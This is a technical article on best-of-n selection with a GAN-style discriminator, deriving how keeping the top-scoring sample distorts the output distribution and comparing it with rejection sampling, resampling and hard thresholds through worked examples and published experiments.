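# Best-of-n selection with a discriminator: how keeping the most realistic sample changes the output distribution

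## Generators, discriminators and four ways to select a sample

Best-of-n selection is a way to get better output from a generative model without retraining it. The model produces n candidates, a second model scores each, and the user keeps the candidate with the highest score. When the score estimates how likely a candidate is to be real rather than generated, this keeps the most realistic-looking one. Researchers have used this method and its close relatives on pictures, text, simulated social media users, and alignment audits, which are simulated interactions that probe an AI model for misaligned behaviour. Selection tends to remove obvious failures, since a garbled picture rarely gets the top score. It also changes how often each kind of output appears, which is hard to notice when every kept sample looks fine on its own.

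The generator produces samples, and the discriminator scores each one with a number between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that the sample is real. The pair is best known from generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which the two models are trained against each other. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) compared the generator to a team of counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. Most users discard the discriminator after training, as *Optimal Budgeted Rejection Sampling for Generative Models* (Verine, Pydi and colleagues, 2024) points out, but selection uses it again to score the generator's samples.

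Azadi, Olsson and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator Rejection Sampling*, did this with images. They used a GAN that generates pictures in the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They added a layer on top of its discriminator and trained that layer on 10,000 ImageNet photographs and 10,000 generated pictures to output the probability that a picture is real.

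Text can be generated and scored in the same way. *Residual Energy-Based Models for Text Generation* (Deng, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) used a language model that read 120 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a book or a news story and produced the next 40. A discriminator then read the whole passage and estimated whether a person or the language model had written the ending. Because a language model picks one token at a time and cannot look ahead, scoring the finished passage with a second model adds useful information.

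### What the score measures

Suppose a discriminator scores a mix of 1,000 real photographs and 1,000 generated ones. Thirty of the real photographs and 10 of the generated ones show a dog on a beach, and nothing else about these pictures indicates their origin. Of these 40 pictures, 30 are real, so the most accurate score for each is 0.75. That score implies that such pictures are three times as common among the real photographs as among the generated ones, since 0.75/0.25 = 3.

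Goodfellow and colleagues proved the general version. For a fixed generator, the ideal discriminator is

D(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_gen(x))

where p_data(x) is the probability of output x in the real data and p_gen(x) is its probability in the generator's output. The proof is short. The training objective adds log D(x) for each real sample and log(1 − D(x)) for each generated one, and training makes the total as large as possible. A single output x therefore contributes, on average, p_data(x) log D + p_gen(x) log(1 − D). Setting the derivative with respect to D to zero gives p_data(x)/D = p_gen(x)/(1 − D), and the only solution is the formula above. Rearranged, it reads

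p_data(x) / p_gen(x) = D(x) / (1 − D(x))

The left-hand side is the density ratio, which is an output's probability density in the real data divided by its density in the generator's output. A score of 0.8 means a ratio of 4, and a score of 0.2 means a ratio of 1/4. If the generator matched the real data perfectly, every output would score 0.5, and the scores would be no help in choosing between candidates.

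Mohamed and Lakshminarayanan (2016), in *Learning in Implicit Generative Models*, derive the same ratio from Bayes' rule. They also explain that a classifier is useful because many generators can produce samples but not the probabilities of those samples, and training a classifier requires only real and generated samples. The formula assumes equal numbers of each. If the numbers differ, Grover, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Bias Correction of Learned Generative Models using Likelihood-Free Importance Weighting*, multiply D/(1 − D) by the number of generated training examples per real one. With 10,000 generated pictures instead of 1,000, the dog on the beach would appear 30 times among the real pictures and about 100 times among the generated ones. The ideal score drops to 0.23, D/(1 − D) drops to 0.3, and multiplying by ten restores the ratio of 3.

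### What the formula assumes

The formula is exact only if the generator and the real data share the same support (the set of outputs with non-zero probability), the training data are unlimited, and the discriminator can represent any function. Real systems meet none of these conditions fully.

If some kind of real output lies outside the generator's support, meaning the generator never produces it, no selection rule can recover it, because selection only discards samples. Selection also fails when the discriminator separates real from generated samples so well that it gives every candidate a zero, because it then can't rank them. Arjovsky and Bottou (2017), in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, showed that when real and generated data lie on thin surfaces inside a much larger space, as images probably do, there is a discriminator that outputs 1 on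 practically every real sample and 0 on practically every generated one. They then froze a GAN's generator after 1, 10 and 25 passes through the training data and trained a new discriminator against each version. The discriminator's error quickly fell to zero, even against the 25-pass generator, whose pictures looked remarkably good.

In *Distributional Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio*, Xu, Wei and Ma (2025) say that high-dimensional data easily violate the assumption of shared support. They replace the density ratio with p_data divided by the average of p_data and p_gen, which is exactly twice the ideal discriminator's score. This quantity always lies between 0 and 2, and it is well defined even where the density ratio is not.

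Limited training data can also make a discriminator's scores unreliable. *Improving Generalization and Stability of Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) constructs a network with one hidden layer that separates real from generated training examples by storing all of them in its weights. Such a network carries no information about the density ratio. *Simulation-based inference via telescoping ratio estimation for trawl processes* (2025) describes a milder form of this problem, in which a finite sample can miss the rare cases where real and generated examples are hard to tell apart. Further training then pushes the scores towards 0 and 1 even though the distributions overlap.

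Goodfellow and colleagues let the discriminator be any function, while an actual network can only adjust a limited set of weights. Azadi and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot compute the ideal discriminator, and their best argument for the approximation is that it seems to work. Grover and colleagues expect an imperfect classifier to reduce a generator's bias without eliminating it. The true density ratio averages 1 over the generator's own output, which gives a check that takes little compute, and Verine and colleagues calibrate their discriminator until it meets this condition. Failing the check is evidence that the ratios are wrong, but passing it proves little because wrong ratios can also average 1.

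### Four selection rules

Best-of-n draws n candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes its use with language models, where the scorer is usually a reward model, a network that predicts which response people would prefer. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) gives an exact formula for how often best-of-n returns each output.

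A hard threshold keeps every candidate that scores above a fixed cut-off and discards the rest.

Rejection sampling keeps a candidate x with probability p_data(x)/(M × p_gen(x)), which is its density ratio divided by M, the largest density ratio of any output. The generator produces x with probability p_gen(x), so the probability of producing and keeping x is p_gen(x) × p_data(x)/(M × p_gen(x)) = p_data(x)/M. This is proportional to p_data(x), so the kept samples follow the real distribution exactly. The acceptance rate, the share of candidates kept, is only 1/M. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) explains that if M is set too low, the rule clips the target distribution, so outputs with ratios above M come out less often than they should.

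Resampling draws n candidates and picks one at random, with weights proportional to their density ratios. Grover and colleagues and Deng and colleagues use it. With n = 1, the output follows the generator's distribution. If the ratios are perfect, the output distribution approaches the real one as n grows.

The table applies each rule to the same four candidates. Their scores are 0.2, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.8, which give density ratios of 0.25, 1, 3 and 4. Rejection sampling uses an assumed value of M = 5.

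| Rule | What it uses | Chance in the choice | Result for the four candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | Ranking only | None, except to break ties | Keeps the 0.8 |
| Hard threshold (cut-off 0.6) | Which side of the cut-off a score falls on | None | Keeps the 0.75 and the 0.8 |
| Rejection sampling | Size of the ratio | Yes, separately for each candidate | Keeps them with probability 5%, 20%, 60% and 80% |
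| Resampling | Size of the ratio | Yes, one draw per batch | Picks one, with probability 3%, 12%, 36% and 48% |

Best-of-n and resampling always return one sample per batch, however bad the batch. A hard threshold or rejection sampling may return several, or none.

Neural networks often get the size of the scores wrong, which matters for selection rules that use it. Suppose the discriminator is overconfident and gives the top candidate 0.95 instead of 0.8, raising its apparent density ratio from 4 to 19. Best-of-n still keeps the same candidate. Resampling now picks it 82% of the time, and rejection sampling needs an M of at least 19, which cuts the chance of keeping the 0.75 candidate from 60% to 16% or less. *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* (2026) describes a common fix, a calibration curve that adjusts the scores without changing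 their order. This can help the rules that use size, but it cannot change which candidate best-of-n keeps.

So best-of-n is robust to a common fault, but it ignores how far apart the scores are. How often an output should be kept depends on whether it is twice as common in the real data as in the generator's output or forty times as common, and a ranking can be the same in both cases. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) connects best-of-n and resampling in one formula. Its method picks candidate i at random with weight exp(r_i/λ), where r_i is the candidate's score and λ is a temperature. If r_i is the logarithm of the density ratio and λ = 1, the weights are the density ratios and the method is resampling. As λ shrinks to 0, the method becomes best-of-n. As λ grows, the pick becomes uniform and the output returns to the generator's distribution.

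### Measuring closeness to the real data

Evaluators of generators separate quality, which *A New Perspective on Precision and Recall for Generative Models* (2025) calls fidelity, from diversity. Precision measures quality as the share of generated samples that look real, and recall measures diversity as the share of the real variety that the generated samples cover. *Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall* (Sajjadi, Bachem and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of real data with two modes, or distinct clusters, and a generator that captures only one. This generator has perfect precision, but its recall cannot exceed one half.

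In *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models*, Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2019) convert every image into a list of features with a pre-trained classifier and draw a sphere around each real image that reaches its third-nearest real neighbour. A generated image counts as realistic if it falls inside any of these spheres, and precision is the fraction of generated images that do. Recall swaps the roles of real and generated images. When they artificially limited the variety of a face generator's output, the faces became cleaner and more alike in pose, colour and background, and the metric showed high precision and low recall.

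Precision and recall of this kind reveal little about proportions. If real photographs are half cats and half dogs, and a filter keeps flawless pictures in a ratio of nine cats to one dog, precision and recall can both be perfect because every picture looks real and both animals appear. Total variation distance detects the shift. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions, and ranges from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they have nothing in common. Here it is (0.4 + 0.4)/2 = 0.4. The precision-recall curve that Sajjadi and colleagues define also reflects the shift, because at one point on the curve both values equal 1 minus the total variation distance.

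KL divergence measures how far one distribution has moved from another. It takes the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities of each output, then averages it over one of the distributions. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The result depends on which distribution is used for the average. For the cats and dogs, it is 0.37 nats averaged over the kept pictures and 0.51 averaged over the real ones. If the filter removes all the dogs, the average over the kept pictures is only 0.69, but the average over the real pictures is infinite. Arjovsky and Bottou likewise note that averaging over the real data penalises missing modes heavily and fake-looking samples hardly at all, while averaging over the generated data does the reverse.

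Two other scores are the most widely used for images. The Inception Score, from *Improved Techniques for Training GANs* (2016), is high when an image classifier confidently assigns each picture to one class and the pictures together cover many classes. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), from *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017), compares the mean and spread of the classifier's internal features for real and generated pictures. A lower FID is better.

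*The Fault in Our Metrics* (2026) still calls FID the most widely used metric, but warns that a low FID can accompany poor coverage of the real data. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues found that a GAN's pictures of lemons and broccoli had quite a good FID despite very low recall. *CADMA* (2026) traces the problem to FID being a single number, which cannot show whether an improvement came from fidelity, diversity or both. Metrics that score fidelity and diversity separately also have flaws, and every current one that *Position* (2025) tested failed many simple sanity checks.

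These measures matter for selection because best-of-n raises the discriminator's score by construction, so a higher score doesn't show that the kept samples are closer to the real data. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, keeping the top response can make a language model's output worse when the scorer is flawed. Even with a perfect discriminator, the kept samples may not be closer to the real data, because best-of-n doesn't use the size of the density ratio.

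## A worked example: best-of-n with a perfect discriminator

If a discriminator scores every output correctly, a short calculation gives the distribution of the samples that best-of-n keeps. Any distortion in that distribution comes from the selection rule. Real discriminators also make errors, which add to the distortion.

### The distribution of the kept samples

Take one possible output, x. Let F(x) be the probability that a single sample from the generator scores no higher than x, and let F_minus(x) be the probability that it scores strictly lower. The n candidates are independent, so all of them score no higher than x with probability F(x)^n, and all of them score strictly lower with probability F_minus(x)^n. Best-of-n returns x if the first of these happens and the second does not, which has probability

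F(x)^n − F_minus(x)^n

*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* proves this for outputs that all have different scores. If several outputs share a score, the formula gives their combined probability, and breaking ties at random divides it among them in proportion to their probabilities under the generator.

Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, needed the same distribution because they were training a language model to imitate best-of-n with a single draw. They write it as the generator's probability times a multiplier. Since F(x) − F_minus(x) is just p_gen(x), the formula factors into

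p_gen(x) × [F^(n−1) + F^(n−2) F_minus + … + F_minus^(n−1)]

The bracket has n terms. For photographs or long texts, any single output is extremely unlikely, so F and F_minus are nearly equal and so are the n terms. The formula then becomes

p_gen(x) × n F(x)^(n−1)

This continuous form is exact when scores vary continuously. The multiplier n F^(n−1) depends only on n and on where the output ranks among everything the generator makes. With n = 4, an output at the median has a multiplier of 4 × 0.5³ = 0.5, so it appears half as often as before. An output at the top appears four times as often, and one at the tenth percentile almost vanishes, with a multiplier of 0.004. The multiplier equals 1 at the 63rd percentile for n = 4 and at the 83rd for n = 16, so best-of-16 makes the top 17% of the generator's output more common and everything else rarer.

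To reproduce the real data, the multiplier would have to equal the density ratio, because p_data(x) is p_gen(x) times that ratio. The two are equal only by coincidence. For instance, best-of-2 reproduces the real data exactly if the density ratio rises linearly with rank, from 0 for the generator's worst output to 2 for its best.

Best-of-n selection can make a good generator much worse. Suppose a generator's density ratios rise evenly from 0.99 for the lowest-ranked output to 1.01 for the highest. Its total variation distance from the real data is only 0.0025. Best-of-4 still multiplies the outputs' probabilities by factors from 0 to 4, because the factors depend only on rank, not on the size of the differences. The distance rises to about 0.47. A generator that matched the data exactly would be unaffected, since every candidate would tie and the choice would be random.

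### Four kinds of picture

Suppose a generator of dog pictures produces junk (garbled images) 20% of the time, dogs indoors (A) 40%, dogs in a park (B) 30% and dogs on a beach (C) 10%. Real photographs are 40% A, 40% B and 20% C, with no junk. The density ratios are 0 for junk, 1 for A, 1.33 for B and 2 for C, and the ideal discriminator's scores are 0, 0.5, 0.57 and 0.67. Pictures of the same kind get the same score.

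For B, F is 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.9 and F_minus is 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6. Best-of-2 therefore returns a B with probability 0.9² − 0.6² = 0.81 − 0.36 = 0.45. This table shows the results of the same calculation for the other kinds and for larger n, where distance means total variation distance from the real data.

| | Junk | A | B | C | Distance | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real data | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.56 |
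| Generator (n = 1) | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| Best-of-2 | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.54 |
| Best-of-4 | 0.002 | 0.128 | 0.527 | 0.344 | 0.27 | 0.59 |
| Best-of-16 | about 0 | 0.0003 | 0.185 | 0.815 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Limit as n grows | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.67 |

Best-of-2 removes four-fifths of the junk and cuts the distance to the real data by more than half. Its multipliers are 0.2, 0.8, 1.5 and 1.9, which happen to be close to the density ratios. The distance rises to 0.19 at n = 3, and at n = 4 the kept pictures are further from the real data than the unfiltered ones were, even though almost none of them are junk.

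The mean score does not show this, because it rises at every step. Between n = 2 and n = 4 it passes 0.56, the mean score of real photographs. This is possible because real photographs include many ordinary ones, such as dogs indoors, which score only 0.5 and make up 40% of the real data. A user who chose n to maximize the mean score would pick the largest n available, though one who knew the mean for real photographs could treat a higher value as a sign of too much selection.

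Pictures of dogs indoors almost disappear, even though they are one of the two most common kinds of real photograph and the generator produces them at exactly the right rate. Best-of-16 returns one about once in 3,500 pictures, so a collection of 1,000 kept pictures has a 75% chance of containing none. This happens because a batch of 16 nearly always contains a picture with a higher density ratio.

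Repeated filtering compounds the effect. Sessa and colleagues point out that applying best-of-n to samples already selected by best-of-n is the same as applying best-of-n² once. Someone who keeps the best of four pictures, and then the best of four of those winners, has used best-of-16. In this example, that moves the distance from 0.27 to 0.61.

### Where the selection ends up

With enough candidates, best-of-n returns only outputs with the maximum score, as *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) observes for language models. When the score is a density ratio, the outputs that score highest are those the generator under-produces most. In the example, these are beach pictures, the least common kind of real photograph.

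The winner can be much rarer than that. Suppose that dogs on surfboards are one in 1,000 real photographs and one in 10,000 generated ones, and that the other proportions barely change. Their density ratio is 10, the highest of any category, so in the limit of large n, best-of-n returns only dogs on surfboards. A person asked for a typical dog photograph would be unlikely to pick one, but a perfect discriminator gives it the top score because such a picture is ten times as likely to be real as generated.

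Reaching that limit takes many candidates. Best-of-n can return a surfboard picture only if at least one of the n candidates is one, and the probability of that is 0.16% at n = 16 and 63% at n = 10,000. At the small values of n that are practical, the output mostly shifts towards a broad group of high-ranking outputs, and the rarest ones have little effect.

### Rejection sampling and resampling on the same pictures

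Rejection sampling reproduces the real distribution exactly in this example. The largest density ratio is 2, so M = 2, and the rule keeps junk with probability 0, A with probability 0.5, B with probability 0.67 and C always. Of 1,000 candidates from the generator, 200 are junk, 400 are A, 300 are B and 100 are C. The rule discards all the junk and keeps 200 A, 200 B and 100 C, which matches the real proportions of 40%, 40% and 20%. The acceptance rate is 0.5, so each kept picture takes two candidates on average, the same number as best-of-2.

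The number of candidates per kept picture varies, which is awkward for a user who wants one result from each batch. Block and Polyanskiy (2023), in *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling*, analyse a version with a fixed batch. It applies the usual acceptance rule to all n candidates and returns one of those accepted, or a random candidate if it rejects them all. The probability that it rejects them all is at most exp(−n/M). In the example this probability is exactly 0.5^n, so it halves with each extra candidate.

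Resampling also works with a fixed batch, and *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* proves an upper bound on how far its output can be from the real distribution. If the weights are density ratios, the KL divergence, averaged over the real data, is at most log(1 + V/n), where V is the variance of the density ratio over the generator's output. For the dog pictures, V is 1/3, so the bound is 0.08 nats at n = 4. The actual divergence is 0.006 nats.

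The next table compares the three rules at equal cost, using the total variation distance from the real data.

| Batch size | Best-of-n | Resampling | Rejection sampling, fixed batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.27 | 0.04 | 0.025 |
| 16 | 0.61 | 0.008 | 0.000006 |

With two candidates, the three rules perform about equally well, and best-of-2 is slightly ahead of rejection sampling. With more candidates, the two rules that use the size of the density ratio improve, while best-of-n gets worse. However, the comparison favors those two rules because it assumes perfect density ratios, and best-of-n needs only a perfect ranking.

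A hard threshold falls in between. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* shows that outputs above the cut-off keep the generator's proportions. A cut-off just above the junk's score leaves A, B and C at 0.5, 0.375 and 0.125, with a distance of 0.10 and an acceptance rate of 0.8. Raising the cut-off above A's score removes every indoor dog at once and increases the distance to 0.40.

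### How far best-of-n moves from the generator

People who use best-of-n on language models often have no real distribution to compare against. They measure the distance from the original model instead, because a model that has moved only a little should keep most of its abilities. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* gives the KL divergence between best-of-n and the original model as

log n − (n−1)/n

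The formula follows from the continuous form of the distribution, in which each kept sample has a multiplier of n F^(n−1). The logarithm of this multiplier is log n + (n−1) log F. Log F averages −1/n over the kept samples, so the average logarithm is log n − (n−1)/n. This value grows slowly with n, from 0.64 nats at n = 4 to 1.84 at n = 16. OpenAI notes that n would have to be around 60,000 to reach 10 nats, a distance that reinforcement learning had reached in OpenAI's summarization work.

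OpenAI stated the formula for distributions without point masses, where no single output has a probability above zero. Individual language model outputs do have probabilities above zero, yet many papers treated the formula as exact for these models. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* disproves the equality with a model that has two equally likely outputs, one of which the scorer prefers. Best-of-n returns the worse output only if all n candidates are the worse one, which has probability 1/2^n. However large n is, the result is never more than log 2, or 0.69 nats, from the original, which is the distance for a model that always gives the preferred output. The formula gives 1.84 nats at n = 16 and 5.9 at n = 1,000, and it keeps growing.

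The KL divergence is always at most log n − (n−1)/n. The gap between this bound and the actual divergence is small if the same output is unlikely to turn up twice in a batch. If no output has a probability above δ, the gap is at most 2n(n−1)δ. For a long text where the most likely output has a probability of one in a million, this is less than 0.0005 nats at n = 16. The gap can be large for short factual questions. With the language model Gemma 9B and the prompt "What is the capital of France?", the formula considerably overestimated the divergence even for n around 20.

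Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, proves the same bound in a different way that shows why ties matter. He starts with n independent standard exponential random numbers, for which the KL divergence between the distribution of the largest and that of a single one is exactly log n − (n−1)/n. An order-preserving function can turn such numbers into any set of scores, and applying the same function to two distributions never increases the KL divergence between them. The divergence can shrink if the function gives several numbers the same score, because this loses information. If the scores are continuous and each belongs to only one output, no information is lost and the divergence equals the bound.

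His method also bounds the total variation distance between the distribution of selected samples and the generator's distribution, at 0.25 for n = 2, 0.47 for n = 4 and 0.78 for n = 16. The distances for the dog pictures are close to these limits, at 0.24, 0.47 and 0.71. The KL divergences are 0.17, 0.57 and 1.62 nats, against limits of 0.19, 0.64 and 1.84.

For comparison, the real photographs are 0.25 nats from the generator by the same measure. Best-of-2 moves a little less than that, and best-of-4 moves more than twice as far. The bound doesn't give the direction of the move, so a small KL divergence shows that the filtered output is still close to the generator, but not whether it is any closer to the real data.

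### Win rate

Another common measure is the win rate, the probability that a kept sample scores higher than a fresh sample from the generator, with ties counting as half a win. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* proves that the win rate is at most n/(n+1). The n candidates and the fresh sample are n + 1 independent draws from the generator. Without ties, each draw is equally likely to score highest, so the highest is one of the n candidates with probability n/(n+1). Ties can only lower the win rate.

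In the example, the win rates are 0.65 for best-of-2, 0.77 for best-of-4 and 0.91 for best-of-16. The limits are 0.67, 0.80 and 0.94. Real photographs, compared with the generator's pictures in the same way, have a win rate of only 0.65, so a method that reproduced the real data perfectly would score well below best-of-16 on this measure.

*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* proves that, with a well-chosen n, best-of-n achieves the optimal win rate, both in the quality of the result and in the number of candidates it needs. The proof assumes a scorer that mostly agrees with the true ranking of pairs of outputs, and an original model that produces good outputs often enough. The result is useful when someone wants one good answer to a question and always giving the same kind of answer does no harm, but it doesn't apply when someone wants a realistic collection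 of outputs, because the win rate rises as the collection narrows towards the top-ranked kind.

### What no choice of sample can fix

A rule that picks one of n candidates can return an output x only if x is among them, which has probability at most n × p_gen(x). So, as Block and Polyanskiy show, no such rule can make any output more than n times as common as it was in the generator's output. If a kind of picture makes up 10% of the real data but 0.1% of the generator's output, raising its share to 10% takes at least 100 candidates per kept sample.

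If the generator never produces a certain kind of picture, the limit is n times zero, so best-of-n can't restore the missing mode. The limit also applies to outputs that exploit a flaw in the scorer. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that best-of-n's chance of finding such an output depends on how often the model produces it and on the number of draws.

Rejection sampling has a related problem when the largest density ratio, M, is enormous or infinite, because its acceptance rate is 1/M. Block and Polyanskiy therefore approximate, leaving out the outputs with ratios above a chosen cutoff and applying rejection sampling to the rest with that cutoff as M. If only the KL divergence between the generator and the real data is known, the number of candidates needed grows exponentially with that divergence divided by the total variation distance one is willing to accept.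 If the variance of the density ratio is also known, the number grows only in proportion to the variance divided by that distance, up to logarithmic factors.

They also prove that, in the worst case, no other rule does much better. So best-of-n doesn't reach the same target with fewer samples, although it can do slightly better for a particular pair of distributions and a small n, as it did with two dog pictures. Verine and colleagues developed budgeted rejection sampling for the practical case in which the user fixes the acceptance rate in advance.

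### Selecting within each prompt or from one pool

Most generators respond to a prompt, such as a caption or a question, so the best-of-n formulas apply to each prompt separately. Keeping one of n candidates for every prompt leaves the mix of prompts unchanged, but the mix of outputs for any one prompt still shifts, as it did with the dog pictures.

Unlike best-of-n within each prompt, filtering one pooled set with a hard threshold can change the mix of subjects. Suppose half the prompts ask for cats and half for human hands, and 80% of the cat pictures but only 20% of the hand pictures score above the threshold. From 1,000 candidates of each, filtering keeps 800 cats and 200 hands, so the share of cats rises from half to four-fifths. Best-of-4 within each prompt would keep the balance, but it would also keep more bad pictures. All four candidates for a hands prompt fall below the threshold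 41% of the time, and best-of-4 still has to return one of them.

Yu, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025), in *CoT-Self-Instruct*, encountered this while generating instructions to train a language model. They scored each instruction by having a model answer it several times and taking the lowest rating a reward model gave any of the answers. They tried discarding every instruction below a single threshold, as an earlier version of the method had done, but this shifted the mix of topics because scores ran higher in some topics than in others. They switched to selecting within prompts, generating 32 instructions from each of 5,000 prompts and keeping the highest-scoring one for each prompt.

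A filter can change the mix of problems in a dataset even when its criterion is beyond dispute. *DART-Math* (2024) examined a set of mathematics solutions built by sampling a model's answers to each problem and keeping the correct ones. The hardest of the five difficulty levels was the most common among the original problems, but the filter dropped more than half of the problems at that level, and the level supplied only 10.5% of the final solutions. The fixed number of attempts per problem was too small for the hard ones. With enough attempts, the models the paper tested could produce a correct answer to more than 99% of a sample of 500 test problems.

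Pooling doesn't change the mix of prompts if the rule is rejection sampling with perfect density ratios, calculated separately for each prompt. Those ratios average 1 over the generator's output for every prompt, easy or hard, so using the same M throughout accepts 1/M of each prompt's candidates on average. Hands would then be as common in the kept set as among the candidates, and the bad pictures of hands would be gone, provided the generator makes some good ones.

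## Image generators: rejection sampling compared with a cut-off score

With exact density ratios, rejection sampling reproduces the distribution of the real data. A real discriminator only estimates those ratios, and the largest one can be so big that the rule discards nearly every sample. Azadi and colleagues addressed both problems in 2018, in the first full treatment of selection with a GAN's discriminator. Diffusion models have since replaced GANs for most image generation, so the method is now mainly of historical interest, but the experiments are still useful because they compared rejection sampling with a hard threshold on the same generator at the same acceptance rate.

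### Discriminator Rejection Sampling

It may seem odd that a discriminator has anything left to offer after training, since the generator has been learning from it all along. Azadi and colleagues suggest that recognising a wrong distribution may be easier for a network than producing the right one, and that training may simply stop too early. Their method, Discriminator Rejection Sampling, works as follows:

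1. Freeze the generator and keep training the discriminator until its performance on held-out data stops improving.
2. Score 10,000 generated samples and use the largest density ratio among them as M. If a later sample has a larger ratio, raise M.
3. Give each new candidate an acceptance probability equal to its density ratio divided by M.
4. Shift all these probabilities with a constant called gamma, then accept or reject each candidate at random.

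The second step is an approximation, because nobody can compute the largest ratio over all possible pictures. Candidates that arrive before M rises are slightly too likely to be accepted. Azadi and colleagues did not worry about this, since M rarely rose after the first 10,000 samples, and rose only slightly when it did.

Gamma was necessary because a few samples with enormous ratios set M, which made the acceptance probabilities of the other samples tiny. In a set of 20,000 generated samples, 98.9% had less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of acceptance.

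The shift works on the odds. If a is the correct acceptance probability, the method multiplies the odds a/(1 − a) by e^(−γ) and converts the result back to a probability:

a × e^(−γ) / (1 − a + a × e^(−γ))

Setting γ to 0 leaves the acceptance probabilities unchanged, while a very negative γ results in almost every candidate being accepted. Azadi and colleagues reset γ for every batch, to the 95th percentile of the log-odds in one experiment and the 80th in another, so a candidate at the chosen percentile has a 50% chance of acceptance.

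Shifting the scores by γ makes the method practical, but the kept samples no longer follow the real distribution, even with a perfect discriminator. Suppose M is 1,000 and γ is −6.9. Three outputs with density ratios of 1, 10 and 1,000 should have acceptance probabilities of 0.1%, 1% and 100%, but the shift changes these to 50%, 91% and 100%. The output with a ratio of 1,000 should be accepted a thousand times as often as the one with a ratio of 1, but it is accepted only twice as often. Unrealistic outputs are still almost always rejected, since an output with a ratio of 0.01 has about a 1% chance of acceptance. The shift therefore leaves the outputs that the generator under-produces most too rare, whereas best-of-n with a large n makes them too common.

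### Twenty-five clusters

Azadi and colleagues used data simple enough to plot, so that they could see what the method did to a distribution. The real data were points in a plane, grouped in 25 round clusters on a five-by-five grid. Each cluster had a standard deviation of 0.05. They trained five small GANs on these points and drew 10,000 samples from each, with and without the filter. A sample counted as high-quality if it lay within four standard deviations of the nearest cluster's centre.

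The filter raised the share of high-quality samples from 70% to 90%. The average number of modes reached stayed at 24.8 out of 25. The standard deviation of the clusters fell from 0.11 to 0.10, which was still about twice that of the real ones.

Counting modes is a lenient test, though, because a mode counts as reached if a single high-quality sample falls in it. Each mode should receive about 400 of the 10,000 samples, so a filter could remove 99% of a mode's samples and the mode would probably still count as reached.

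Even this lenient test showed a weakness in the hard threshold. In an appendix, Azadi and colleagues compared the two rules at matched acceptance rates, with and without the extra discriminator training.

| Selection rule | Extra discriminator training | Modes reached | High-quality samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 25 | 75.6% |
| Hard threshold | No | 4 | 99.8% |
| Hard threshold | Yes | 20 | 89.3% |
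| Rejection sampling with gamma | No | 25 | 81.2% |
| Rejection sampling with gamma | Yes | 25 | 89.8% |

With the fully trained discriminator, rejection sampling and the threshold produced almost the same share of high-quality samples, but the threshold missed five modes. With the other discriminator, the threshold reached only four modes, even though its share of high-quality samples was the highest in the table and practically equal to the 99.9% for real data.

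The threshold loses modes because the density ratio depends on how often the generator produces similar samples, as well as on their quality. Suppose two clusters each hold 4% of the real data, and the generator puts 2% of its samples in the left one and 8% in the right one. Even if every sample is flawless, the ratios of real to generated density are 2 and 0.5. A threshold of 1 keeps the whole left cluster and deletes the right one. Rejection sampling with M = 2 keeps all of the left cluster and a quarter of the right, so the samples kept from each cluster equal 2% of the candidates. A hard threshold can't thin out an over-produced mode in this way when all of the mode's samples score alike.

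Azadi and colleagues don't explain why the less trained discriminator did so much worse. A likely reason is that its scores still differed between clusters in ways that had little to do with the current density ratios, since the generator had been changing throughout training. A strict cut-off then keeps only whichever clusters happen to score highest. A rule that accepts samples at random gives the other clusters some chance of being kept, so errors in the scores distort the clusters' proportions before they eliminate any cluster.

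The experiment didn't include best-of-n. But with a large n, best-of-n also takes nearly all its samples from the top of the ranking, so it should lose modes in much the same way.

### What the ImageNet scores left out

Azadi and colleagues then applied the filter to a Self-Attention GAN, at the time the best published generator of ImageNet pictures. They had improved it by training it further at a much lower learning rate. They generated 50,000 pictures with and without the filter and repeated this four times.

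| Generator | Inception Score | With filter | FID | With filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 52.34 | 61.44 | 18.21 | 17.14 |
| Improved | 62.36 | 76.08 | 14.79 | 13.57 |

Higher Inception Scores and lower FIDs are better. The paper's abstract gives the last figure as 13.75, apparently with two digits swapped.

For the improved generator, the Inception Score rose by 22% while FID fell by only 8%. A filter can raise the Inception Score more easily than it can lower FID, because the Inception Score is higher when a classifier can place each picture confidently in one class, and Azadi and colleagues found that the accepted pictures were easier to classify than the rejected ones. The Inception Score also doesn't use the real photographs. A generator that produced only one clear picture for each of the 1,000 classes would score close to the maximum. FID does use the real photographs, but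 it combines quality and variety in one number, and the paper reports neither recall nor the mix of classes among the accepted pictures. The results are therefore consistent with a loss of variety within classes.

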